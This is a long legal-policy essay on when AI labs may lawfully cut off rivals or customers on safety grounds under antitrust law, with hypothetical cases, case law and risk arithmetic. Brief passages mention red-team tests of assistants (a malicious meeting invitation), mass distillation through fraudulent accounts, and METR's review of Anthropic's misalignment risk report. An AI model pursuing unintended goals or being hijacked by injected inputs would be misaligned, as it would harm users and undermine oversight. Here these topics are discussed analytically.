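If Kestrel signs a promise not to compete with Arden, the two companies have made an agreement, so Section 1 of the Sherman Act and Article 101 TFEU could apply even if Arden is not dominant. A court would usually still have to find that the restriction harmed competition, and such a finding is unlikely if Kestrel can easily buy a similar model without making the promise.

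### Cut-offs for reasons other than safety

In the best-known cases where an AI lab cut off a competitor or a competing tool, the lab did not justify the decision mainly on safety grounds.

In June 2025, Anthropic cut most of its direct supply of Claude models to Windsurf, the maker of a coding tool, when OpenAI was reportedly about to buy the company. Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, said the company had received less than five days' notice and had wanted to pay for the full supply. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan said it would be "odd" to sell Claude to OpenAI. He also said Anthropic was short of computing power and preferred customers it expected to keep. OpenAI's purchase fell through, another company bought Windsurf in July, and Windsurf regained access to Claude. The restored access suggests that Windsurf's expected owner mattered more to Anthropic's decision than the shortage of computing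 power.

Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to its models in August 2025. It told *Wired* that OpenAI's technical staff had breached its terms by using Anthropic's coding tools before the launch of GPT-5. OpenAI replied that testing competitors' models was standard in the industry and helped improve safety, and that Anthropic still had access to OpenAI's API. Anthropic said it would continue to allow access for benchmarking and safety evaluations. The safety argument in this case came from the company losing access, and it had some force because a lab needs to test a competitor's model to find its flaws and warn others about them.

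Disputes over outside tools have mostly concerned money and reliability. Anthropic's monthly subscriptions include a large amount of Claude use at a fixed price, which can be far cheaper than buying the same use through the API. In January 2026 Anthropic stopped outside coding tools such as OpenCode from running on these subscriptions, saying that the tools posed as Claude Code and caused faults that it struggled to diagnose. In April it stopped subscriptions from covering OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent, saying that it had not designed them for such heavy use. OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, who had by then joined OpenAI, complained that Anthropic had copied popular features into its own product and then shut out the open-source one.

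Users could still run these tools by paying API prices, so Anthropic had not refused access, but its own tool kept the cheaper rate. If Anthropic were dominant, a competition authority could ask whether an equally efficient toolmaker could pay the API price and still make a profit, a question that would have little to do with safety.

### The distillation accusations

Safety was a central issue in the disputes with Chinese labs. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It said that models distilled this way might lack safeguards against uses such as developing biological weapons or carrying out cyberattacks, and that foreign governments could use them for military purposes and surveillance. It also complained that distillation let the labs catch up with American companies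 and weakened American controls on chip exports. OpenAI made similar accusations against DeepSeek that month in a memo to a US House committee. The three labs did not immediately respond to reporters' requests for comment.

The number of exchanges gives some indication of how hard the labs tried to copy Claude, but it does not measure how much their models learned or show whether anyone used the results to cause harm. Anthropic's terms already forbade the campaigns when they took place, which supports the view that a contract does little to stop a determined copier. Anthropic says it found the campaigns by analysing traffic and linking accounts.

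Anthropic could have objected to the extraction campaigns without a ban on competing models. It does not sell Claude in China, and the accounts were allegedly fraudulent, so the campaigns would have broken its other rules even if the companies behind them had never planned to compete with it. A ban on false identities and mass extraction would cover the conduct Anthropic described while still letting an honest competitor train on Claude's output under agreed safety conditions. Anthropic would then have to rely on the free-riding argument to justify excluding that competitor.

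## Restrictions agreed between companies or ordered by governments

A lab that acts alone can usually refuse to serve a rival, because no lab is clearly dominant. It loses that protection if it agrees on the restriction with other labs, since the law on agreements applies to firms of any size. If a government order leaves a lab no choice about a restriction, the lab has generally not broken competition law by imposing it.

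### Agreements between competing labs

Suppose Arden and two other labs agree not to sell small security firms such as Kestrel a model that can write exploit code. If Arden had refused alone, Kestrel could have bought from one of the others, but the agreement takes that option away. Lawyers call this kind of joint refusal a group boycott.

American courts judge agreements under Section 1 of the Sherman Act by one of two standards. Agreements to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output are ordinarily illegal "per se", which means that courts condemn them without examining their effects (Felstead, 2025, *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*). A good motive does not save them. Most other agreements come under the rule of reason, which lets the companies point to benefits for competition.

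The Supreme Court once treated nearly all group boycotts as illegal per se, including those that companies defended on safety grounds. In *Radiant Burners* (1961), a manufacturer complained that the American Gas Association had refused to give its gas burner a safety seal after tests that its competitors influenced, and that gas companies would not supply gas for burners without the seal. The Court held that these facts, if true, would violate antitrust law. Since *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* (1985), courts have mostly applied the per se rule only to boycotters that have market power or control something a rival needs to compete. Three labs could meet that condition if they had the only models that find a certain class of flaw.

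Competitors can also break the law by exchanging information that helps them coordinate. If Arden warns another lab about a new jailbreak, the two can still compete as hard as before. But if Arden reveals its next release date or the customers it plans to drop, the other lab can adjust its plans without a signed agreement. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) said that properly designed sharing of information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns.

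### Whether competition itself can be the danger

Labs often say that competition pushes them to release models before they are safe. The Supreme Court rejected a very similar argument in *Professional Engineers* (1978). The National Society of Professional Engineers forbade its members to discuss prices until a client had chosen an engineer. It argued that competitive bidding would tempt engineers to cut corners and lead to unsafe buildings and bridges.

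The Court held that Congress had already decided in favour of competition, so a court applying the rule of reason could not ask whether competition was good or bad for a particular industry. It therefore did not examine whether bidding made bridges less safe. An industry that believed it was special could ask Congress for an exemption.

An agreement between labs to release models more slowly, on the grounds that racing is dangerous, would conflict with this ruling. An agreement that improves what the labs sell would be easier to defend. For example, they could develop a common test for jailbreaks and argue that hospitals prefer models that pass it. The engineers' ban also covered both simple and complicated projects, so an agreement limited to one dangerous ability would look less like a general attack on competition.

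Antitrust experts disagree about how far *Professional Engineers* allows AI companies to make safety agreements with each other. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) collected anonymous views on such agreements. One expert thought the ruling arguably stops agencies from weighing safety benefits against harm to competition, and feared that officials who did so once would soon be asked to weigh other social goals. Another thought the rule of reason could handle legitimate cooperation. These views are compatible if the cooperation leaves labs free to compete on what they release and when.

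### The European exemption

Article 101(3) allows agreements that restrict competition if they meet four conditions on progress, consumer benefit, indispensability and remaining competition. An agreement between labs to share details of stolen accounts would probably qualify, because it would make each lab's service safer, no lab could compile the full list alone, and the labs would still compete on price and quality.

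An agreement between labs to hold back new models for six months would be much harder to justify under competition law. It would slow technical progress in the ordinary sense and make customers wait longer for a better product. To defend it, the labs would have to count as a benefit the prevention of attacks on people who never bought a model.

The Commission has counted benefits of that kind before. In 1999 it exempted an agreement in which manufacturers of most of Europe's washing machines promised to stop making the least energy-efficient ones. It estimated that the benefit to society from reduced pollution was more than seven times the extra cost of buying more efficient machines. However, its 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors require the people who benefit to overlap substantially with the consumers in the affected market. Buyers of washing machines benefit from cleaner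 air along with everyone else, but residents of a town whose water supply Arden protects may not have bought anything from any lab.

European law has a second way to allow agreements that restrict competition. In *Wouters* (2002), the Court of Justice accepted a Dutch rule against partnerships between lawyers and accountants because it protected the proper practice of law. In *Superleague* (2023), the Court held that this exception does not cover agreements whose object is to restrict competition, and a court could easily put a joint delay in that category.

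### Whether Project Glasswing is a joint refusal

Singh argues that Glasswing, the programme that gave selected organisations early access to Claude Mythos, may break Section 1 in two ways. First, the partners may be collectively refusing outsiders access to the model and to what they learn from it. Google, for example, could secure its browser months before a smaller competitor got access. Second, the partners exchange technical information and best practices in private, which could align their behaviour in the market.

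A joint refusal claim requires an agreement to exclude someone, and the publicly known facts mostly involve one supplier choosing its customers. Anthropic owned the model and could withhold it from small security firms without anyone's consent. Its contracts with CrowdStrike and the others are agreements, but agreeing to supply one customer does not amount to agreeing to refuse another. In *NYNEX v. Discon* (1998), the Supreme Court held that a boycott can be automatically illegal only if it involves an agreement between direct competitors.

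A supplier can still be central to a boycott. In 2000 the federal appeals court in Chicago upheld a ruling against Toys "R" Us, which had persuaded toy makers not to sell certain toys to discount warehouse clubs. Each toy maker agreed on the understanding that its competitors would too, which turned separate deals into an agreement among the toy makers. Singh cites no comparable evidence here, such as a message from CrowdStrike asking Anthropic to keep smaller security firms out, or a promise to partners that their rivals would have to wait.

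Anthropic widened the programme and released a public version of the model within about two months, which also makes a cartel less likely. But that version's safeguards blocked much security work, so excluded security firms remained at a disadvantage for longer.

Information exchange is a more realistic concern, because the partners agreed to it and some of them compete. News of a flaw in OpenBSD would not help two security companies raise prices, but discussions of best practice could extend to product plans. Singh also worries that the partners' practices could become industry standards that newcomers struggle to meet.

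To deal with these risks, Singh recommends a business review letter. A company describes a plan to the Justice Department, which says whether it currently intends to challenge the plan. The Department issued several such letters quickly during the COVID-19 pandemic, when medical suppliers wanted to cooperate on protective equipment and medicines. In a review of Glasswing, the Department could have limited the exchange to security risks, asked how long the exclusivity needed to last, and checked that partners used Mythos only to protect systems and not to improve the products they sell.

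### The lawsuit over a slowdown

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay asking leading labs to slow down and let outside evaluators check their safety work. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four people who pay for the companies' chatbots sued in *Buist v. Anthropic*. They allege that the companies agreed to improve competing products more slowly, and seek an injunction and triple damages.

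The complaint relies almost entirely on public statements. According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), the complaint describes a deal "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". It contains no internal documents and does not claim that the safety concerns are fake. Under *Professional Engineers*, sincere concern would not excuse an agreement to restrict output, so the subscribers do not need to prove pretext.

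The subscribers must prove an agreement. The Supreme Court held in *Twombly* (2007) that similar behaviour by competitors is not enough, because companies often react to one another without agreeing on anything. Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that the subscribers accept that each company may slow down by itself and that the companies may ask Congress for regulation or an exemption.

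The executives' public statements were vague. Musk replied "Dario is right", which endorses an opinion without promising anything. Altman agreed on the need to "pace the frontier", but *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that his definite promise was that OpenAI would also give independent evaluators the kind of access its employees have, which a lab can do without delaying any models. The most useful fact for the subscribers is probably a statement by OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. Discovery could show what the companies discussed.

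The complaint also treats Amodei's request for an antitrust waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating. The inference is weak because a careful company that found the law unclear would make the same request. Accepting this inference would discourage companies from consulting the authorities before they act.

The subscribers may also have difficulty showing harm. Anthropic and OpenAI both released stronger models in November, and the subscribers would have to prove that better ones would otherwise have arrived sooner. The court does not appear to have ruled on any of these points by early December.

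An actual agreement to pause would be easier to judge. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed in 2023 that labs test their models for dangerous abilities and that, when one model fails, every lab pause work on similar models until someone has investigated. They described four versions, which Felstead examines under Section 1:

| Version | What the labs do | Antitrust risk, according to Felstead |
|---|---|---|
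| Voluntary pause | Each lab decides for itself, under public pressure | Low, because the labs have agreed on nothing |
| Pausing agreement | The labs sign a contract to pause when a model fails | Considerable, because courts may treat it as an agreement to restrict output |
| Mutual auditor | Each lab separately promises the same auditor to pause if any lab's model fails | Uncertain, though objective tests would support using the rule of reason |
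| Legal requirement | The labs pause because a law or regulator tells them to | None |

The auditor version resembles the Toys "R" Us arrangement, since each lab deals only with the auditor but stops work because of what a competitor's model did. An auditor that no lab controls is easier to defend as an intermediary than a retailer protecting its own sales, but a court may still treat the arrangement as a joint restriction.

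### Whether the labs need a waiver

Amodei wrote that the American government did not need to join the labs' discussions but would have to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or legislation before starting.

Who is right depends on what the labs want to do. In 2025, without a waiver, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran safety tests on the other's public models and published the results. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, already have an arrangement to share safety information. Evan Miller, in *4 Paths to AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, likewise thinks the labs have more room for joint safety work than the argument over a waiver suggests. But if the labs want to agree on release dates or pauses, Altman's confidence is hard to justify.

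American officials have been unsympathetic. FTC Chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for safety regulation while seeking antitrust exemptions, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. In October the Trump administration called the companies' request "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to protect their lead. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* says the companies asked for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, which goes well beyond Amodei's waiver for conversations.

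Congress is divided over an antitrust exemption for AI companies. Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to one. But Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that other senators had secured a narrow exemption in that year's defence bill, at least at an early stage. The subscribers say in their complaint that Congress has enacted no such exemption.

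Outside government, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a "ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. Most of the experts whom the U.S. Chamber of Commerce consulted opposed an exemption but wanted guidance from the agencies. One pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Felstead is more favourable to new legislation and argues that even an unfounded fear of antitrust liability can stop labs from cooperating on safety.

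The agencies could remove some of that fear without Congress by replacing the general guidelines on cooperation between competitors that they withdrew in 2024. They asked for views on a replacement in February 2026. They could also answer individual requests, through business review letters from the Justice Department or advisory opinions from the FTC. Neither would stop a private lawsuit like *Buist*. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act offers some protection from such lawsuits, because companies that notify the government of a qualifying joint research project or standards programme generally face single rather than triple damages.

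The European Commission's competition chief, Teresa Ribera, believes that competition between AI companies reduces risk, according to Law360. This could happen if customers leave a lab with poor safeguards, though they may not notice a danger to other people. The Commission also cannot grant an American-style waiver. Constantin points out that it stopped granting individual exemptions in 2004, so companies must judge for themselves whether their agreements meet Article 101(3), but they can ask for an informal guidance letter if their question is new and unresolved.

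An American waiver would not protect the labs in Europe. In *Wood Pulp* (1988), American exporters argued that a US statute exempted their export association from antitrust law. The Court of Justice answered that the statute allowed the association but did not require it, so the exporters could have obeyed both legal systems. A waiver for safety conversations would also allow those conversations without requiring them.

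### Joint safety standards

The antitrust scholar Herbert Hovenkamp writes in *Antitrust and AI's Threat to Humanity* (2026) that courts are unlikely to accept a bare agreement to restrain innovation, although a grave enough threat might change their minds. He argues that competitors seeking profit cannot be trusted to choose the right amount of innovation. He prefers standard-setting organisations, because courts now judge genuine standards under the rule of reason and usually defer to the experts who write them. The United States has about 600 of these organisations, and their members may even agree not to use a product that the organisation has found unsafe.

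*Eliason* (1980), a ruling about commercial refrigerators, shows how tolerant courts can be of standards. A manufacturer whose design failed a sanitation standard had to prove either that it was discriminated against in favour of its competitors or that the conduct as a whole was plainly anticompetitive and unreasonable. Under a standard that labs adopted for customers of dangerous models, Kestrel would have a weak case if it failed a login test that applied to every customer. It would have a stronger case if the standard required 500 employees, because a firm's size has little bearing on whether intruders can steal its password.

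Courts have punished companies for manipulating industry standards. In *Allied Tube* (1988), makers of steel pipes for electrical wiring recruited about 230 people to attend the National Fire Protection Association's annual meeting and vote against allowing plastic pipes in a fire-safety code. The plastic pipes lost by 394 votes to 390. In *Hydrolevel* (1982), a company's competitors used false statements to get an engineering society to condemn its boiler safety device. A standards body run by the largest AI labs would be open to the same abuse, particularly if it also decided which smaller companies could buy the labs' models.

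### Restrictions that governments order

A government can solve the labs' antitrust problem by ordering the restriction itself. In *Ladbroke* (1997), a dispute about exclusive rights to take bets on French horse races, the Court of Justice held that European competition rules apply to a company's conduct unless the law requires that conduct or removes every possibility of competing. The company remains responsible if the law only encourages the conduct or makes it easier.

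*Deutsche Telekom* (2010) shows how strict this is. The German company charged competitors so much to use its local telephone lines, relative to its own retail prices, that an equally efficient competitor could not make a profit. The German regulator had approved the wholesale charges and capped the retail prices. Deutsche Telekom still lost, because it could have applied to raise its retail prices, which would have reduced the squeeze on competitors' margins.

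Suppose a regulator orders Arden to stop intruders from using its model but lets Arden choose how. If Arden then cuts off all forty security firms, it cannot blame the regulator, because it could have tried vetting them. If the regulator instead orders Arden not to supply any outsider, Arden has no choice, and Kestrel's complaint is against the regulator.

### Cybersecurity and access to cars

A company with a general duty to make its product secure may have even less freedom than Arden has in that example if another law requires it to give competitors access. The Court of Justice considered this conflict in *A.T.U. and Carglass v FCA Italy* on 5 October 2023.

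Modern cars have a diagnostic port that lets repairers read fault codes and change settings. EU Regulation 2018/858 requires manufacturers to give independent repairers access to this information. FCA Italy, part of the carmaker Stellantis, made repairers register, pay for a subscription and connect to its server before they could run diagnostics. Morgan Lewis' *European Court of Justice Facilitates Access to Vehicle Data* (2023) explains that the company justified these requirements under UN Regulation 155, which requires carmakers to protect vehicles against cyberattacks. Two repair chains, A.T.U. and Carglass, challenged FCA Italy's requirements in Cologne.

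The Court held that a carmaker could impose only the conditions listed in Regulation 2018/858. UN Regulation 155 did not change this, because it expressly does not affect laws on access to vehicles and their data. The Court therefore ruled against FCA Italy without considering whether the company's login system made cars safer or whether a cheaper system would have worked as well.

The ruling was good for competition, but according to IGARR's *EU* (2025), a note from a car-regulation research institute, it prevented manufacturers from adopting effective measures against attacks through the diagnostic port. The European Commission amended the rules in *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/699* (2026). According to Noerr's *Delegated Regulation sets out new guidelines for secure gateways*, EU law now sets out in detail for the first time which security measures carmakers may use and which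 unlawfully restrict access. The trade association EGEA (2026) notes that the new rules took effect on 23 June 2026 and allow access restrictions that are proportionate, justified and documented.

The amendment came more than two and a half years after the judgment. Such a delay would be far more serious for AI, where a model can go from unique to ordinary in six months. A law that gives Kestrel a right to use Arden's model should therefore specify from the start which security conditions Arden may impose, or let a regulator add them quickly. No EU law gives Kestrel such a right today, so *Carglass* would not stop Arden from requiring secure logins.

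### The June 2026 export controls

The US export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's newest models are the clearest example so far of a government closing an AI model to customers. The European Commission objected that such controls "should not be discriminatory", according to Euronews' *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* (2026).

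That was a diplomatic complaint. EU competition law governs companies, so the Commission could not have used it against the American government. A case against Anthropic would have had to be based on conduct that the order did not require.

Anthropic went further than the order required by also shutting out Americans. It said it could not check users' nationalities, which was a convincing reason on the first day. That reason would have become less convincing if the controls had lasted a year, since Anthropic now asks some applicants to its cybersecurity programme for a passport. Under *Deutsche Telekom*, a dominant lab in that position would have to explain why it had not used its remaining freedom to serve Americans.

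*Ladbroke* and *Deutsche Telekom* concerned the laws of EU countries, and neither settles whether an order from the US government gives a company the same excuse. The reasoning in *Wood Pulp* suggests that it might, because the American exporters lost on the ground that their government had not required their conduct.

After access returned at the end of June, the restrictions on Fable 5, including its new classifier, were Anthropic's own unless the government had made them a condition of lifting the controls. A lab that wants to rely on such a condition later should get it in writing, because informal pressure from officials is closer to encouragement, which does not excuse a company under *Ladbroke*.

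### Securing weights under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to adequately protect the model and the equipment it runs on against cyberattacks. Labs that sign the Act's more detailed code of practice must decide which attackers they need to withstand, including criminals outside the company and dishonest employees. They must then protect unreleased weights against those attackers, for example by tracking where copies are stored, encrypting them and limiting who can access them.

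These duties are meant to prevent theft and do not stop a lab from publishing its weights or licensing them to a competitor. Under the code, the duties end for a given model once the developer makes its weights available for download. The code also exempts a model less capable than one whose weights are already public, on the marginal-risk reasoning that a thief would gain little by stealing it.

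Arden therefore could not tell Kestrel that EU law required Arden to keep its weights private. It could say that the law requires any copy to be well protected, and refuse to place one on computers that are not. If Kestrel offered to run the model in a data centre that met the same standard as Arden's, Arden would need some other reason to refuse.

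## How a regulator can test a safety claim

European and American authorities have rejected most of the security reasons companies gave for shutting out rivals, but they checked different things in different cases. An authority investigating an AI lab could combine those checks into one procedure, which it would need only if competition law already limits what the lab may do.

The procedure must be able to clear a lab as well as condemn it. Bologa (2026) makes this argument in *Europe Can Open Phones to Rival AI* about phone companies that object to opening their systems. These companies profit if people think openness is dangerous, but that doesn't settle whether the danger is real or whether the proposed access would make it worse. To avoid prejudging a case, officials could write down, before they see the lab's evidence, which findings would convince them that the lab is right.

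### Six questions

1. Did the lab document the danger before the rival became a threat? In *Kent*, the Tribunal doubted Apple partly because it found almost no internal documents linking the restrictions to security. An authority should ask for dated test results, incident reports and messages. Late documents don't prove pretext, though, because a new model can create a danger and strengthen a rival in the same week.
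2. Does the restriction reduce the danger? In *Epic v. Google*, Google's warning screens appeared for trustworthy and criminal websites alike. A lab can offer better evidence by repeating a past attack against its new rule. If the intruder could still get in through a customer whom the rule exempts, the rule has not stopped that attack.
3. Do the lab's own products and partners follow the same rule? In the dealer-data dispute, CDK and Reynolds cut off Authenticom but kept supplying their own subsidiaries. An exemption can be fair if the exempt product gives its users less dangerous output, as Arden Guard does. A rival that adopts the same design should then get the same exemption.
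4. Can people get an equivalent elsewhere? *Bronner* depended on whether the rival had a substitute. For an AI model, the authority must also find out whether attackers have one, since that determines the marginal risk.
5. Would vetted access protect people nearly as well? Apple's commitments on the iPhone payment chip opened a sensitive interface to developers who met published criteria. The authority should find out which checks the lab tried and, if it tried none, why not.
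6. Has the lab published criteria, set deadlines and arranged appeals? In *Superleague*, the Court of Justice objected to football bodies that could exclude competitors without transparent criteria. A danger can be real even if the lab has no such procedures, but an authority can order the lab to add them without first deciding whether it is honest.

An authority can often answer the second question by experiment. Under the July 2026 Android decision, users can choose to let an assistant skip certification on their phone, and Google warns that scammers could exploit this. Bologa wants independent experts to test whether the safeguards withstand such abuse. The experts could, for example, pose as scammers and count how many volunteers they persuade to skip certification. Persuading one volunteer in three would strongly support Google's warning.

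Bologa also proposes tests for assistants that ask for access, such as sending one a malicious meeting invitation or withdrawing its permission to read the calendar halfway through a task. Google's assistant would face the same tests as its competitors. This would extend the decision's existing rule that Google's own services must meet the same certification conditions as everyone else's. Arden could likewise run Arden Guard and Kestrel's scanner through the same simulated attack and show the authority what an intruder obtained from each.

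Different tests can disagree about which model is more dangerous. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, already on sale in spring 2026, did slightly better than Claude Mythos Preview in simulated attacks on company networks, according to The Decoder. Yet Epoch AI's index put Mythos Preview months ahead at exploiting flaws. A lab could cite the index as evidence that its model was uniquely dangerous, and a rival could cite the simulations to dispute that. The authority should test the models on the task that the lab says is dangerous and give each one the same tools and budget.

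Officials shouldn't simply add up the six answers. A restriction that prevents no harm fails even if the lab wrote careful memos about it and applied it to everyone, while one that prevents a great deal of harm may pass despite poor paperwork. The dates of documents and the treatment of partners are mostly evidence of the lab's motive, whereas the tests of the restriction and its alternatives show whether the restriction was necessary.

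### Motive and necessity

If the authority looked only at a lab's motive, it could allow a closure that goes too far and forbid one that is justified. Arden's engineers might close the model to all forty security firms because the break-in frightened them, when secure logins would have kept the intruder out. Or Arden's sales staff might push for the closure to ruin Kestrel, when no available check would have stopped the next attack.

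Motive still matters, because it affects how far an authority can trust the lab's account of facts that outsiders can't check. American courts also reject a justification that is a pretext. One kind of evidence about motive is whether the lab has accepted losses for safety before. In October 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered a critic by listing safety measures that he said had cost the company a great deal, including strict biological safeguards and the delay of Mythos. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) agrees that the measures were costly, but also reports Amodei's own point that someone could suggest an ulterior motive for each.

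A lab's record of delaying models for safety deserves limited weight. A lab that delays a model loses sales now, but it may gain a reputation for safety that helps it sell later models. Even a lab with an excellent record can be wrong about a particular customer.

An authority can use a simple calculation to combine several pieces of evidence about motive. Suppose Arden closed its model to the forty firms but kept serving a large bank. The authority compares two explanations. Under the safety explanation, Arden would have closed the model to the firms even if it sold no scanner. Under the exclusion explanation, it did so only because it sells one. Before looking at the evidence, the authority considers them equally likely, so the odds are 1 to 1.

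Each piece of evidence then gets a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing that evidence under the exclusion explanation divided by its probability under the safety explanation. A ratio above 1 favours exclusion and a ratio below 1 favours safety. All the figures here are invented:

| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Odds of exclusion afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Arden closed the model nine days after Kestrel won a big hospital contract from Arden Guard | 3 | 3 to 1 |
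| Arden's engineers had warned about stolen logins two months before that contract | 0.5 | 1.5 to 1 |
| The bank that kept its access had weaker login rules than Kestrel | 2 | 3 to 1 |

The final odds are 1 × 3 × 0.5 × 2 = 3, or 3 to 1 for exclusion, which is a probability of 75%.

Multiplying the ratios assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent once the true explanation is known. That would be false if, for example, the same sales manager had picked the date of the closure and exempted the bank. The authority would then be counting one person's influence twice. If it gave those two facts a combined ratio of 4 instead of 6, the odds would fall to 2 to 1.

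The result also depends on the starting odds. An official who initially thought safety was four times as likely as exclusion would end with odds of 3 to 4 for exclusion, and would still think safety the likelier explanation. Courts are unlikely to decide cases by such arithmetic, but officials who use it have to state how much each fact counts, including the facts that help the lab. A 75% chance that Arden acted to exclude its rivals is not evidence of whether closing the model was necessary.

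### How much protection refusal adds

To judge whether a refusal is necessary, an authority should compare it with the best alternative, because almost any restriction looks valuable when compared with completely open access. Suppose, again with invented figures, that Arden's model could help cause a single disaster, such as a long failure of the power grid, that would do €5 billion of harm. The yearly probability of the disaster is 2% if anyone can use the model, 0.3% if only vetted customers can, and 0.1% if Arden refuses all outsiders. Multiplying the probability by the harm gives the expected loss per year.

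| Access | Yearly risk | Expected loss if the harm is €5 billion | Expected loss if the harm is €50 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 2% | €100 million | €1 billion |
| Vetted | 0.3% | €15 million | €150 million |
| Refused | 0.1% | €5 million | €50 million |

If the harm is €5 billion, Arden could truthfully tell the authority that refusal prevents €95 million of expected loss a year compared with open access. But vetting would prevent €85 million of that, so refusal adds only €10 million. Suppose that, compared with vetting, refusal costs hospitals and other customers €60 million a year through higher prices and worse scanners. An authority that weighs the added safety against that cost would choose vetting, because refusal does €50 million a year more harm than good.

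If the harm is €50 billion, refusal adds €100 million of protection compared with vetting. The loss of competition is still €60 million, so refusal is now better by €40 million. The two options are equal when the harm is €30 billion.

A strict test of alternatives can give different answers. If a court will strike down the refusal only when vetting protects people equally well, it will uphold the refusal whatever the size of the harm, because vetting leaves three times as much risk. In the €5 billion case, the court would let Arden impose a €60 million loss on its customers for a safety benefit worth €10 million.

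A looser version of the test can produce the opposite error. Refusal lowers the risk by 1.9 percentage points and vetting lowers it by 1.7, so vetting gives about 89% of the protection. If a court applying the American standard found vetting "virtually as effective", it would strike down the refusal even in the €50 billion case, where the refusal does more good than harm. The percentage doesn't show the value of the remaining protection, which is €100 million a year in that case and €10 million in the other.

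Balancing therefore gives better answers when the figures are good, but they seldom will be. Nobody has enough experience of disasters caused with AI models to tell a 0.3% risk from a 0.6% one. An authority can still test a range of risks. If the risk under vetting could be anywhere from 0.2% to 1%, then in the €5 billion case refusal adds between €5 million and €45 million a year. Both figures are below €60 million, so the authority can choose vetting without knowing the exact risk. In the €50 billion case the range is €50 million to €450 million, which falls on both sides of €60 million, so the authority would need better evidence or a cautious default.

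Any such calculation needs two corrections. The 0.1% should include attacks that succeed only because refusal left hospitals with worse scanners. Comparing expected losses also treats a small chance of a catastrophe as equal to a moderate loss that is sure to happen. Many people would pay extra to avoid the catastrophe, especially if it could kill people, so it is fair to count the larger harm at more than its expected value.

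### When to defer to the lab

If an authority wrongly lets Arden keep its API closed, it can order Arden to reopen it the next year. But if it wrongly orders the API opened and an intruder uses it to shut down a hospital, a later ruling can't reverse the patients' deaths. Officials also know far less about the model than its developers do. Both points favour letting the lab decide when the evidence is unclear.

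The argument for deference has limits, however. A lab's expertise in how its model works gives it no special insight into how much customers lose when a rival disappears, and the lab has a financial interest in the answer. Harm to competition can be permanent too, because a firm of Kestrel's size could go bankrupt in months and would not come back when the API reopened.

A more serious problem is that a lab can justify almost any restriction by assuming a large enough disaster. In the example, Arden wins whenever the authority accepts a harm above €30 billion, so it has a strong incentive to claim €50 billion. An authority should therefore demand as much evidence for the size of the harm as for its probability. Arden could describe which systems an attacker would reach, how long repairs would take and why existing backups would fail. An unsupported claim that the model might cause a catastrophe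 shouldn't count for much, since every leading lab could make it about every new model.

A time limit helps when the authority doesn't know which figures are right. Suppose it gives even odds to the €5 billion and €50 billion harms. Refusal then prevents an additional €55 million of expected harm a year and costs €60 million, so the two options are almost equal. Keeping the model closed for three months while experts study the worst case costs about €1.25 million more than the harm it prevents. Once they have the answer, the right choice is worth €40 million or €50 million a year more than the wrong one, depending on which harm figure is correct. A short closure costs little by comparison, provided Kestrel can survive it.

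The authority could allow an emergency closure for 90 days. The closure would then end unless the lab shows that the danger remains and that it has tested a less restrictive measure. The lab should bear this burden because a 90-day closure could last for years if the authority had to prove that the danger had passed. A fixed date is also better than relying on the lab's own forecast, as Anthropic's sudden release of Fable 5 showed.

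During the 90 days, Arden could pay Kestrel's costs of switching to another model, or run the scans itself and send Kestrel the findings. Either option would keep a competitor in business while the experts work, without giving an outsider attack code.

### Who can check the evidence

A competition authority can compel a lab to hand over documents, but it usually can't test an AI model itself. The most detailed outside checks of a lab's safety claims so far come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing goals nobody had intended. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough. They found Anthropic's report "far from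 adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

The reviewers judged the conclusion separately from the evidence for it, which is a useful approach for a competition case. METR (2026) had done the same in May with an earlier Anthropic report on AI that automates research. It found that Anthropic had concluded too much from a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". It still agreed that the risk was very low, because other evidence had appeared since. An authority could similarly find that Arden was right about the danger even though its memo was badly argued.

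The October review also had limits. METR relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report and called its own work "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review. It did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions, but a competition authority couldn't accept an expert report that the lab could suppress.

Anthropic benefits from showing in its *Risk Report* (2026) that its models are safe, whereas a lab defending the exclusion of a rival benefits from showing that its model is dangerous. An authority should compare the two kinds of account. If Arden told evaluators in May that its monitoring caught nearly every attack, it would have to explain in July why monitoring couldn't make Kestrel's access safe. There may be a good explanation, such as an attack in June that the monitoring missed.

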